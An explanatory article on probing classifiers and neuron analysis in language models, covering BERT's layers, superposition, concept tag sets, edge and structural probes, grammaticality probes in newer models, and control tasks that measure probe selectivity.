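# Probing classifiers, neuron analysis and concept labels in language models

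## Representations, neurons and concept labels

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text. As it processes a sentence, it turns each word into a long list of numbers whose meanings nobody chose. A probing classifier, or probe, is a tool for finding out what information those numbers contain. A researcher collects the numbers a trained model produces for many words, then trains a second, much smaller model to predict a known property of each word from them, such as whether it is a noun. If the small model does well on words outside its training data, the numbers contain information about whether a word is a noun. Neuron analysis is used to find which individual numbers carry this information.

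*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method back to about 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. They wanted to understand the vectors, which worked well in applications even though little was known about what was in them.

Probing and neuron analysis both require a name for the concept being studied. In this literature, a concept is a property that a group of words or texts share, anything from a suffix to a topic. A concept label is the name or tag that identifies which concept a word, a text or a neuron belongs to. For years, researchers used labels that linguists had written for other purposes.

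### From a sentence to a vector

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) annotate the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA" in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*. The same sentence can serve as an example input to BERT, a model that Google researchers published in 2018 and that many probing studies examine. BERT is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The smaller of the two main versions in *BERT* (2018) has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

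A tokeniser first splits the sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces, so a rare name may be split into several tokens. Each token starts out as a vector of 768 numbers that depends only on the token and its position. The starting vector for "capital" therefore doesn't reflect whether the word means a country's capital city or a bank's funds.

The 12 layers then revise the vectors one after another, and each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions: for every token it computes a weight for each token in the sentence, forms a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result to the token's own vector. The vector for "capital" thereby takes in something of "USA". The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, handles each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes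 each of these through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768, and adds the result to the vector as well. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who leave out the rescaling steps between the parts, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

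The representation of "capital" at layer $\ell$ is the part of $h_\ell$ at the position of "capital". Older papers call it the hidden state, and newer ones use "residual stream" for the running sum it comes from.

BERT gives each token 13 vectors, counting the starting vector as a layer, for a total of 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) search all of these in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. When a word has several pieces, they use the last piece to represent the word. For a property of a whole text, researchers usually average over its words or take the vector of a special marker that BERT puts at the start of the input. Attention in BERT covers the whole sentence, whereas in GPT-type models a token receives information only from tokens to its left. In such a model, the representation of "capital" in the example contains nothing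 about "USA" at any layer, because "USA" comes later.

### Two things called a neuron

The word "neuron" has two meanings in this field, and researchers do not always say which they intend. Durrani and colleagues, like most studies from the BERT years, use it for one dimension of the hidden state, such as number 312 of the 768 at layer 5. Sajjad and colleagues extend the term to one dimension of any component's output, so a BERT layer has 768 neurons and one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) has 64. In most recent work, a neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of the MLP, after the nonlinear function. BERT has 3,072 of those per layer and 36,864 in all.

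In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use a thought experiment about word vectors to distinguish neurons from arbitrary coordinates. If we multiply all the vectors by an invertible matrix $M$, then apply $M^{-1}$ just before the next weights, the two cancel and the model behaves exactly as before, even though the vectors' coordinates have changed. The coordinates of such a space are therefore arbitrary in principle, and Elhage and colleagues say the same of the transformer's residual stream. This doesn't work inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately, so mixing them first would change the result. They call a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they use "neuron" only for coordinates in such a basis.

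By that standard, a hidden-state dimension is not a neuron. The older studies still have value, because whether a few hidden-state dimensions carry a property is an empirical question, but there is less reason to expect that they do. Mixing up the senses of "neuron" can also distort a result. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after the second matrix. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, the sets were about 100 times smaller.

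### Directions, and neurons with several concepts

Most probes are linear classifiers. For each tag $t$ the classifier holds one weight per dimension, $w_t$, and a constant $b_t$, and it computes the score

$$s_t = w_t \cdot h + b_t,$$

that is, it multiplies each number in the representation by its weight and adds up. The tag with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts only the weights and constants; the language model stays frozen. Even so simple a probe is not small. With 768 dimensions and a set of 73 tags it has 56,064 weights, enough to raise the worry that it memorises words, which researchers check with a measure called selectivity.

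Geometrically, $w_t$ is a direction in the space of representations, and the score measures how far a representation lies along it. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with weight 1 on one coordinate and 0 on all the others, but a concept's direction need not match any single neuron's. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation, with known counterexamples.

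A neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, in which case it is called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built a tiny network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour's direction. This interference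 does little harm if features rarely occur together. But each axis of the plane now responds to at least four of the five features, so a neuron corresponding to one axis would appear polysemantic.

It is less certain that this happens in large language models than the idea's popularity suggests. Barez and colleagues list it as a hypothesis and point to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for every feature. Cammarata (2026) offers another account, which *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites as its motivation. In this account, much of the apparent jumble may be one neuron generalising step by step across related patterns, and some neurons look polysemantic only because the observer has missed what the patterns have in common.

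Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation $h$ as a much longer vector $z$ with few non-zero entries and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $D$ is the rebuilding step. The first term measures the error in the copy, the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. With an eightfold expansion, a 768-dimensional representation would get a dictionary of 6,144 units, each with its own direction. No labels enter the training, so the units come out nameless and somebody has to decide afterwards what each one stands for.

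### The tag sets

Probes get their labels from tag sets, which are fixed lists that linguists or psychologists defined in advance. Here are the labels Sajjad and colleagues give to four words of the example sentence.

| | Obama | receives | in | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | – | s | – | – |
| Part of speech | NNP | VBZ | IN | DT |
| Semantic tag | PER | ENS | REL | DEF |
| CCG supertag | `NP` | `((S[dcl]\NP)/PP)/NP` | `PP/NP` | `NP/N` |

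The part-of-speech tags are those of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. For example, VBZ marks a third-person singular present-tense verb, and DT marks a determiner. These tags are the most common target of probing studies, but they distinguish meanings only coarsely. Abzianidze and Bos (2017) complain in *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* that "no" and "every" both get DT although they mean nearly opposite things, and that "and", "or" and "but" all get the same tag, for coordinating conjunctions. Their own 73 semantic tags, grouped into 13 classes, separate such words, giving "no" the tag NOT and "every" the tag AND. The semantic tags ignore grammar, so "green" gets COL, for colour, whether it is a noun or an adjective.

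CCG supertags, from combinatory categorial grammar, record how a word combines with its neighbours. A category `X/Y` combines with a `Y` on its right to form an `X`, and `X\Y` combines with a `Y` on its left. The tag for "receives" describes a verb that forms a declarative sentence by taking a noun phrase ("Netanyahu") and then a prepositional phrase ("in the capital of USA") on its right, and a noun phrase ("Obama") on its left. To predict this tag, a probe must use information about much of the sentence, whereas the word alone is often enough to predict a part-of-speech tag.

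WordNet, a lexical database of English, labels word senses. It groups synonyms into sets, one per sense, and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". For example, `bank.n.01` is the sloping land beside water, and the financial bank has a separate entry. *Evaluating Scoped Meaning Representations* (2018) describes WordNet senses as one of the five annotation layers of the Parallel Meaning Bank, the multilingual collection for which Abzianidze and Bos designed their tags. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary from psychology, sorts words into categories such as `posemo` (positive emotion), which includes "love", "nice" and "sweet". Since it works by look-up, "nice" gets the same label in "a nice mess" as in "a nice day".

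Even expert tags can be disputed. Sajjad and colleagues tag "USA" as GEO, but Abzianidze and Bos's scheme uses GEO for places like the Alps and the Nile, and GPE (geo-political entity) for countries. If a probe learned to tag "USA" from one annotation, its answer would count as wrong under the other.

### Encoded, used, and rightly named

A high score from a probe invites three conclusions, and they need separate evidence.

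The weakest conclusion is that the representation encodes the concept, meaning that one can predict the label from the vector. Probing directly tests only this conclusion, and the result depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the language model.

A stronger conclusion is that the model uses the information, so that changing it would change what the model outputs. Belinkov explains that a probe cannot establish this because it is trained separately from the model, and the model's own task plays no part in the experiment once the researcher has extracted the vectors. The information can be a by-product that the model doesn't use. This caution is now standard. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats it and gives the usual remedy, which is to remove the direction the probe found and measure how the model's performance changes.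 Some philosophers would make use part of the definition of "representation". Harding (2023) holds that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information for its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties every claim about representation to one task and makes such claims less general. Most probing papers call the vector a representation regardless of what the model does with it.

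Then there is the label. A probe can predict "good service" in restaurant reviews almost perfectly and still measure something other than service. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let $T$ be 1 if the reviewer liked the service and 0 if not, let $N$ be the same for the food, and compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

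When $\alpha = 0.5$, $s_2$ gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to reviews that criticize it. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticizes it, so both are perfect on the usual measure of ranking accuracy. But rewriting only the remarks about the food changes $s_2$ by 0.5 without changing $s_1$.

Klein found the same thing in real models. In one test, the opinions on food and service agreed in 90% of the training reviews, and nine linear readouts of Qwen2.5-7B were equally accurate at detecting praise for the service, within a margin of 0.01. Edits that changed only the opinion of the food still shifted their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they are based on the 41% of 210 edited reviews that two language-model judges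 accepted as clean. Training on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated removed much of the effect.

Neurons can also be mislabeled. Sajjad and colleagues describe a case from Poerner and colleagues (2018), who examined a neuron that seemed to stand for horse racing, based on the sentences that activated it most. When they generated new text to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, they found that it responded to racing in general. The first label was too narrow because of the sentences that happened to be in the collection.

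### What a probe cannot look for

A probe can test for a property only after someone has defined it and annotated examples of it. Belinkov counts this among the method's inherent limits. It restricts research to existing annotated datasets, which are often in English and cover a limited range of properties, and steers researchers toward properties they already believed to matter. More elaborate annotations are also scarce. For example, the first release of the Parallel Meaning Bank had complete, hand-checked analyses for just over 3,000 sentences.

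For example, a probe trained on Penn Treebank tags cannot reveal whether a model separates "no" from "every", because both words are tagged DT. The probe's accuracy would be the same whether the model distinguishes them sharply or not at all. Semantic tags would reveal this distinction, but only because Abzianidze and Bos included it in their tag set.

Sajjad and colleagues raise the possibility that models may organise language into categories of their own, in which case an analysis in human categories would be incomplete or wrong. Barez and colleagues define a concept in a way that does not require it to have a natural human description. One way to avoid the problem is to group representations first and name the groups afterwards. Michael, Botha and Tenney tried a version of this in 2020. Some of their clusters matched familiar properties, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, while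 others matched nothing that the common datasets annotate. A year later, Belinkov still described their work as an isolated effort.

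## Probing experiments with ready-made linguistic tags

Despite this limit, researchers usually start from a corpus that linguists have already annotated. Belinkov describes the parts of such an experiment in a compact notation. The original model is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, after training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$. At layer $l$ it produces the representation $f_l(x)$. A probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$ pairs inputs with tags $z$, and the probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a predicted tag $\hat{z}$. The outcome is a performance measure such as accuracy, written

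$$\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P),$$

where the brackets list what the number depends on.

Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) ran a typical experiment in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. Their $f$ is RoBERTa, an optimised version of BERT with 12 layers. Their $\mathcal{D}_P$ comes from Universal Dependencies, a collection of hand-parsed texts in many languages, and has 17 part-of-speech tags and 36 dependency relations (such as "subject of"). Their $g$ is a network with two linear layers, which they trained on the word vectors from one chosen layer. For dependency relations, they gave the probe two vectors joined end to end, one for the word and one for its head, the word it depends on. In "a black car", for example, the probe should label "black" as an adjectival modifier of "car". On English text, the probe reached 95.6% accuracy for parts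 of speech and 90.9% for dependency relations.

A probe that must choose one tag usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If $s_t$ is the score for tag $t$ and $h$ the representation, then

$$p(t \mid h) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{s_{t'}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(z^{(i)} \mid f_l(x^{(i)})\big).$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, the cross-entropy loss over $N$ annotated words. Suppose there are only three tags, and the probe scores "dogs" in "The sailor dogs the hatch" as 2 for verb, 1 for noun and 0 for adjective. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since "dogs" is a verb here, it adds $-\log 0.67 = 0.41$ to the sum. If the correct tag had been adjective, it would have added 2.41.

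The procedure developed over about three years. Köhn (2015) and Gupta and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers on word vectors that were the same in every sentence. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) used the hidden states of a translation network to find out how much grammar it had learned from translating, since it had none built in, unlike some earlier translation systems. Alain and Bengio proposed the same technique for image models that year. Adi and colleagues (2017) tested whether a single vector for a whole sentence contained information about its length, words and word order. Conneau and colleagues (2018) assembled a suite of such tests, including tests for tense and parse tree depth, and compared the probes' performance with that of humans and of probes on untrained networks.

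### Edge probing

When one vector stands for a whole sentence, it is hard to tell which word's representation held the information. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia et al., 2019) therefore returned to the vectors of individual words. In its method, edge probing, the probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text, called spans, and predicts a label for the span or for the relation between the two. Given "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", it should output the semantic role of the thing eaten. The probe has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information about context must already be in the spans' vectors.

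The probe pools each span into one vector, joins the two vectors and applies a small two-layer network. Since a pair of spans can have several labels, the probe gives each label its own yes-or-no probability and is trained with binary cross-entropy. The baseline applies the same probe to BERT's context-free starting vectors. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the 24-layer BERT-large.

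| Task | Starting vectors | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents (noun phrase, verb phrase) | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependency relations | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entity types (person, organisation) | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (do two phrases mean the same thing?) | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles (was the doer aware of the act?) | 81.6 | 84.1 |
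| Relations (cause and effect) | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Part-of-speech tagging has the highest score, but context contributes only 8.8 points of it. Context adds 15 points or more to constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, but just 2.5 to the proto-roles, which depend most on meaning. Much of the large gain on relations can come from information about which words occur in the sentence. If "caused" is one of them, for example, the relation is probably cause and effect. For ELMo, a recurrent network that preceded BERT, a baseline that was also given the sentence's words captured over 70% of the gain.

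Tenney and colleagues ran two more checks on ELMo. First, they replaced its trained weights above the word level with random ones. The probe still scored higher than it did on the starting vectors, and the learned weights accounted for a little over 70% of the full model's improvement over those vectors. Second, they let the baseline probe see two words on each side, which closed 79% of the gap to the full model, so most of what the probes recovered was available from a word's immediate neighbours. The rest does seem to involve longer distances, since the full model's score on dependency relations fell by only 7 points when eight words separated a word from its head.

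Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used the same kind of probe to find out which layers hold which information. They let the probe for each task take a weighted sum of all layers,

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a),$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and training sets the numbers $a$ and $\gamma$ together with the probe. The average layer, $\sum_\ell \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$, is the task's centre of gravity. In a second measurement they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer added to the F1 score.

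Both measurements gave the same general order: parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Older language-processing software ran its separate programs in roughly this order, which explains the paper's title. However, the largest gains in F1 came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that the probes can label from shallow cues. The probes already tagged 89% of words correctly at layer 0.

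The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the lower layers of the 12-layer BERT labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after a probe had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked.

The averages can also mislead because a task with half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 20 has its centre of gravity at layer 12, where it has no weight. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) adds that the weights come from the training data alone, so they don't show which layers matter on unseen text. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) argues that the choice of tag set also affects the results. The broad order, syntax before semantics, has nevertheless lasted. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes it as an emerging consensus about large language models and partially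 confirms it with a geometric method that averages the vectors of sentences with a shared structure.

### A parse tree as a set of distances

Edge probing supplies the pairs of words and asks for the label. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the tree itself could be recovered. A dependency tree links every word except the root to its head, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "Obama receives Netanyahu", both names depend on the verb, so each is at distance 1 from "receives" and they are at distance 2 from each other. The structural probe is a single matrix $B$, and it predicts the distance between words $i$ and $j$ as

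$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top} \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big).$$

Training adjusts $B$ to minimise the absolute difference between this number and the true distance, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence and then over sentences. Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because this worked better in practice. To turn the predictions into a tree, they connected the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance, then measured the share of links that matched those in the Penn Treebank.

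At layer 15 of BERT-large, 82.5% of the links were correct, compared with 48.9% for joining each word to the next and 59.8% for an ELMo with a randomly initialised layer. A second matrix, trained so that the squared length of a transformed vector matched a word's depth in the tree, identified the root of the sentence about 90% of the time. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but letting $B$ project onto more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain.

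Two later papers qualified this result. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with an ordinary parser of the same small size, trained on the same kind of vectors. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. Hewitt and Manning had expected a less constrained probe to parse better, since theirs tests the strict hypothesis that one distance measure fits every pair of words. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested probes on Jabberwocky sentences, which are grammatical but use nonsense words. The probes did worse on these, which suggests that they had partly relied on word meanings, though BERT still led a simple baseline by 20.4 points.

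These numbers describe BERT and ELMo, which both date from 2018, rather than the models in use today. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on BERT-large and two somewhat newer models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The probes still found syntactic links far more accurately than raw distances between activations did, but they favoured words close together. Accuracy was already about 0.4 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the subject and verb were three words apart. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb made the subject harder for the probes to find. At a depth of ten links in the tree, the probes did no better than the raw activations.

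Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that the predictability of the words made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the Jabberwocky result, but a probe can still exploit the meaning of an unlikely English word, whereas invented words have no meaning.

### Grammaticality in newer models

Probes can also read the parts of a sentence from the vector of its final full stop. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained linear probes to recover the subject, verb and object from that vector in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, with high accuracy. Their explanation is that the vector is approximately a sum of bindings between words and roles, passed through a linear map. For "the actor will see the chef", the sum is

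$$f_{\text{actor}}\, r_{\text{subj}}^{\top} + f_{\text{see}}\, r_{\text{verb}}^{\top} + f_{\text{chef}}\, r_{\text{obj}}^{\top}.$$

If the role vectors are linearly independent, some vector $u$ has a product of 1 with $r_{\text{subj}}$ and 0 with the other two. A linear probe can multiply the sum by $u$, which leaves $f_{\text{actor}}$. Probes that Zhang and McCoy constructed from the formula performed about as well as trained ones. The evidence is narrow, since all the sentences followed one template with 77 occupations and five verbs, and the approximation captured somewhat over 60% of the variance in the language models.

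A language model assigns every sentence a probability, but an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one because people make errors. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, and it is probably more likely to appear than a correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. Some linguists have argued that language models do not distinguish grammaticality from likelihood. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for this distinction in the hidden states of six models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, none of them trained to follow instructions.

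Wang and colleagues made their own training labels. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg and damaged each one by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling the words in a five-word window. They labeled the originals grammatical and the damaged versions ungrammatical. Some labels are wrong, since Claude Opus 4.6 classified 6.28% of a sample of damaged sentences as acceptable. They then trained a linear probe to separate the two classes using the hidden state of the last token, usually a punctuation mark. They chose the layer using held-out damaged sentences, and it was generally in the middle of the model, such as layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

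The main test used sentences that people had written or judged. BLiMP consists of minimally different sentence pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA has single sentences, each labelled as acceptable or not, and SyntaxGym has groups of related sentences. The comparison score was the log-probability that the model gives a sentence, divided by the sentence's length. For pairs, accuracy is the share in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. AUC is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores above a random ungrammatical one from anywhere in the dataset, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and a single number appears where both ends round to the same value.

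| Model | Score | BLiMP pairs | BLiMP AUC | CoLA AUC | SyntaxGym AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probability | 0.78 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.51–0.55 |
| | Probe | 0.84–0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Probability | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.49–0.54 |
| | Probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.67–0.71 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Probability | 0.79–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.52–0.56 |
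| | Probe | 0.80–0.81 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.55–0.60 |

The probe's advantage over probability is larger when the sentences being compared have little in common. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair use nearly the same words, so other influences on probability largely cancel out, and probability does better than the probe in some constructions. Probability beat the probe in all six models on pairs that test ellipsis (the omission of repeated words). Across unrelated sentences, length and rare words obscure the grammatical signal in the probability, but the probe can still detect it.

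The probe might be detecting anything odd about a sentence. Wang and colleagues checked this with pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". On these pairs, unlike in the earlier comparison, probability did clearly better than the probe. The two scores correlated only weakly to moderately, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and dataset. Adding the log-probability to the probe's inputs did not consistently improve its performance, perhaps because the hidden states already contain much of that information. A separate linear probe on the last token's vector explained 51% to 68% of the variance in log-probability.

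The probe was trained only on English but also worked in other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, its AUC was 0.83 on Swedish and 0.65 on Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, probability still did better than the probe in all four models tested. The information is also spread widely across neurons (here, hidden-state dimensions). Wang and colleagues selected about ten neurons in total from all the layers, and a probe on those alone still worked well. Probes on random sets of the same size did worse, but better than chance.

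The results show that a model's hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that its sentence probabilities don't reveal, and that a probe trained on crude damage can detect this distinction in errors of quite different kinds. The probe did have one advantage in the comparison, because it was trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples of good and damaged sentences, while the probability score used none. The results therefore don't show that a model uses a separate judgement of grammaticality when it generates text.

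### Languages with few annotations

Wang and colleagues could create labels without annotators because randomly corrupting an English sentence nearly always makes it ungrammatical. Labelling parts of speech and names requires annotators, and most languages have few annotated texts. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) report what they describe as the first systematic probing study of models for African languages. They relied on three datasets from the research community Masakhane, which limited them to testing parts of speech, named entities and the topics of news articles. They chose six languages that appear in all three datasets: Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin.

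Their probe had one hidden layer of 50 units, and they applied it to every layer of seven models. For parts of speech they reported selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy it can get by memorising random labels. As in English, information about individual words peaked in the middle to late layers, whereas accuracy on news topics was much the same throughout. Models trained on a language or later adapted to it usually did best on that language. The exception was Luganda, for which the best named-entity scores came from a model adapted to isiXhosa and three close relatives. That model had not been trained on Luganda text, but Luganda belongs to the same Bantu family as those four languages.

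Igbo had the lowest selectivity in every model, at most 7.6 points, compared with up to 43.1 for isiXhosa. Aduah and Meyer suggest that the models' training data contained too little from Igbo's language family, the Volta-Niger languages. Their figures only partly support this, because AfriBERTa was trained on Igbo but had a selectivity of −0.8 for it, while XLM-R-base was trained on no Volta-Niger languages and reached 6.0. The models may represent Igbo poorly, or something about the Igbo annotations or vocabulary may make the test less sensitive. With only one annotated dataset per property, it is hard to tell which.

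### What a score means on its own

A probing score of 87.8, Belinkov's example, can be high or low depending on the property. In the edge-probing results, it would be poor for parts of speech, where BERT's starting vectors alone reach 88.1, but excellent for constituents, where all the layers together reach 87.0. A score well above a suitable baseline shows that the representation encodes the property, at least for text similar to the probing dataset. Early studies often went further and treated a probe's success as a measure of the representation's quality, or even as an explanation of how the model did its own task. Such conclusions call for caution, because *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probing for syntax failed to explain how well models performed on targeted tests of syntax.

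A low score supports even less than a high one, because it can come from too few labels, the wrong layer or an unsuitable probe. Adi and colleagues took it to mean that a property was absent from the representation, or at least not there in a useful form. If the structural probe had been the only one available, some links would have seemed absent from the representation, even though a parser of the same size recovered them from the same kind of vectors.

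## What a probe's accuracy measures

Even a score far above the baseline is ambiguous, because a probe learns from its own training labels. The vectors may already separate nouns from verbs clearly, leaving the probe little to learn. Or they may only identify the word, and the probe has learned from its examples that "table" is usually a noun. The Penn Treebank provides about 950,000 tagged words for training, enough for a probe to learn the usual part of speech of many words. Alain and Bengio had likened probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared them to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials.

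### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured a probe's capacity to memorise by training a second probe of the same design on random labels. To build this control task for part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word type (each distinct word in the corpus) one of the 45 tags, matching the tags' frequencies in real text. Every occurrence of the word then got that tag. If "dogs" was assigned the tag for determiners, it counted as a determiner both in "the dogs bark" and in "the sailor dogs the hatch". The second probe was trained to predict these tags from the same vectors as the first. Because grammar doesn't help with this task, the probe has to memorise each word's tag, and it can only guess when a word did not occur in training.

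Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. In Belinkov's notation, with $\mathcal{D}_{P,\mathrm{Rand}}$ for the dataset with random tags,

$$\mathrm{SEL} = \mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P) - \mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_{P,\mathrm{Rand}}).$$

These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, in per cent. The restricted linear probe must pass all its information through 10 numbers.

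| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one also gets 92.8% of the random tags right. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence that the vectors encode grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 12 points on random tags and by only 0.1 on real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not help here.

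The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The larger one was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often mistook singular names ending in "s" for plural names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for plurals and for names into a distinction that the representation may not make.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, and several earlier studies had found the same. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, which may make it easier for a probe to identify a word and predict its usual tag. Probes on the second layer were nearly as accurate while relying less on word identity.

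So selectivity depends on how easily a probe can memorise words, as well as on grammar. This may partly explain why Aduah and Meyer found much lower selectivity for Igbo than for isiXhosa. IsiXhosa uses one long word where many languages use several, so a test text is likely to contain many words that never occurred in training and whose random tags the probe can't have memorised.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

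Another check is to keep the real labels and randomise the model's weights, as Tenney and colleagues did with ELMo above the word level. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. When the probes had all the labelled data, an untrained LSTM scored within 3 points of the best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 points on CCG supertags. With 1% of the labels, the untrained LSTM scored below every trained model and below the simple rule of giving each word its most frequent tag. The same reduction in labels lowered the best trained model's score by only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

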